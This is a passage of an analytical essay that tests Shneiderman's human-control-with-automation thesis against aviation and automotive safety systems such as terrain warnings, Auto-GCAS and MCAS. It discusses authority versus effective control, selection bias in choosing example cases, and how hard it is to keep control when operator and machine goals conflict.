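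Terrain warnings support his main claim. The accident record shows that more capable warning systems left crews better able to avoid the ground, which is enough to refute the view that more automation always reduces human control. More generally, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people who were more aware of their situation tended to perform better, although the association was moderate and does not prove that awareness was the cause.

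Shneiderman's "human control" combines authority, the ability to intervene, with effective control, the ability to get the outcome one wants. He classes airbags and anti-lock brakes as high in automation and low in human control because they act too fast for anyone to intervene. Drivers do lack authority over these systems, but they have a better chance of surviving a crash or stopping on an icy road with them. Auto-GCAS is similar. Separating the two meanings makes his case stronger, since some of his exceptions also increase people's effective control.

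Terrain warning systems give only limited support to Shneiderman's larger ambition of combining high human control with high automation. He thinks this combination is most needed for complex, poorly understood tasks, and accepts more computer control for predictable ones. Detecting a hill in an aircraft's path is a fairly well-defined problem, usually solvable with a good map and an accurate position. Success there does not show that designers can do as well when nobody can say in advance what the right answer looks like.

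### Choosing the cases afterwards

The list of features has an obvious weakness, which is that its author can look at systems known to have worked and pick out whatever they have in common. With nine features and only a handful of systems, some matches are likely by chance. Suppose each feature had an even chance of being present in any system, independently of the others. The chance that three successful systems would all share at least one of the nine is:

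1 − (7/8)⁹ ≈ 70 percent

Requiring one failed system to lack the same feature only lowers the chance to about 44 percent. Real features do not occur at random like coin tosses, but a shared feature needs better support than a few matching examples.

The best support comes from comparisons in which little else changed. F-16 pilots flew the same type of aircraft over the same terrain before and after Auto-GCAS. The system succeeded where warnings had failed, which supports acting late enough to avoid unwanted interventions. But it also took over the response from the pilot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Studies of cars with warnings and with automatic braking provide better evidence for the value of acting automatically rather than only warning, because they compare large numbers of similar vehicles.

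An explanation is also more credible when someone predicted the result beforehand. Bainbridge described the loss of unused skills in 1983, decades before polyp-detection software, so that explanation of the Polish result wasn't invented to fit the data. But nobody seems to have predicted from general principles that pilots would accept Auto-GCAS while ignoring warnings. Its developers learned through testing what pilots would tolerate.

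The list may leave out features that matter just as much. Honeywell's engineers used its recorders to find and correct the causes of unwanted alerts over many years. Shneiderman considers records of failures and near misses essential to reliable systems. A system that starts with mediocre data and improves may do better than one that has every feature on the list but gives its engineers no way to learn from mistakes.

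A fairer test would score new systems before their safety records are known. Researchers could write down how much time each system gives the operator, how often it will interrupt safe work and which errors it shares with the operator, then predict its safety record. Until someone does that, these features are best treated as hypotheses. The best supported are giving the operator enough time, not sharing the operator's errors and producing few unwanted alerts, because there are cases where each was missing and a clear account of how its absence caused harm.

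### When the operator and the machine have the same aim

Terrain warnings also avoid the harder problem of conflicting goals. Their designers and the pilots both want the aircraft to miss the ground, so almost every disagreement is about the facts and ends once the facts are clear. At Mount Salak, the system warned of high ground ahead, and the captain thought the warning was wrong.

A positive-sum result may be impossible if the aims conflict. When a pilot wants one outcome and a machine is set to bring about the opposite, their chances of success add up to 100 percent, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Both chances can rise together when the pilot and the machine are working towards the same outcome. The success of terrain warnings therefore depends on the pilot and the machine having the same goal, and it is not evidence that people would stay in control of a more capable machine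 if its goal conflicted with theirs.

When the pilot's and the machine's aims match, the pilot can give up some discretion and still be more likely to get the intended result. Authority matters much more when the aims differ, because the ability to stop the machine may be the pilot's only protection. Eraslan and colleagues describe one kind of shared control in which a person and an automatic system push on the same stick or steering wheel, each towards its own goal, and the person can override the system by pushing harder. This would be of little use if the machine were stronger or if the person could not tell what it was doing.

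MCAS is the nearest example of such a conflict among the aircraft systems. Boeing and the pilots both wanted a safe flight, but a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Their formal ability to cut it off did not save them. Although the cause was bad data, the crew faced the same immediate problem as if the system had been built to oppose them.

Auto-GCAS is a smaller example of aims that differed in part. Some pilots complained when it interrupted strafing runs, because they wanted to dive for longer than it allowed. Making the system intervene as late as possible could largely resolve this conflict, which was only over when to pull up.
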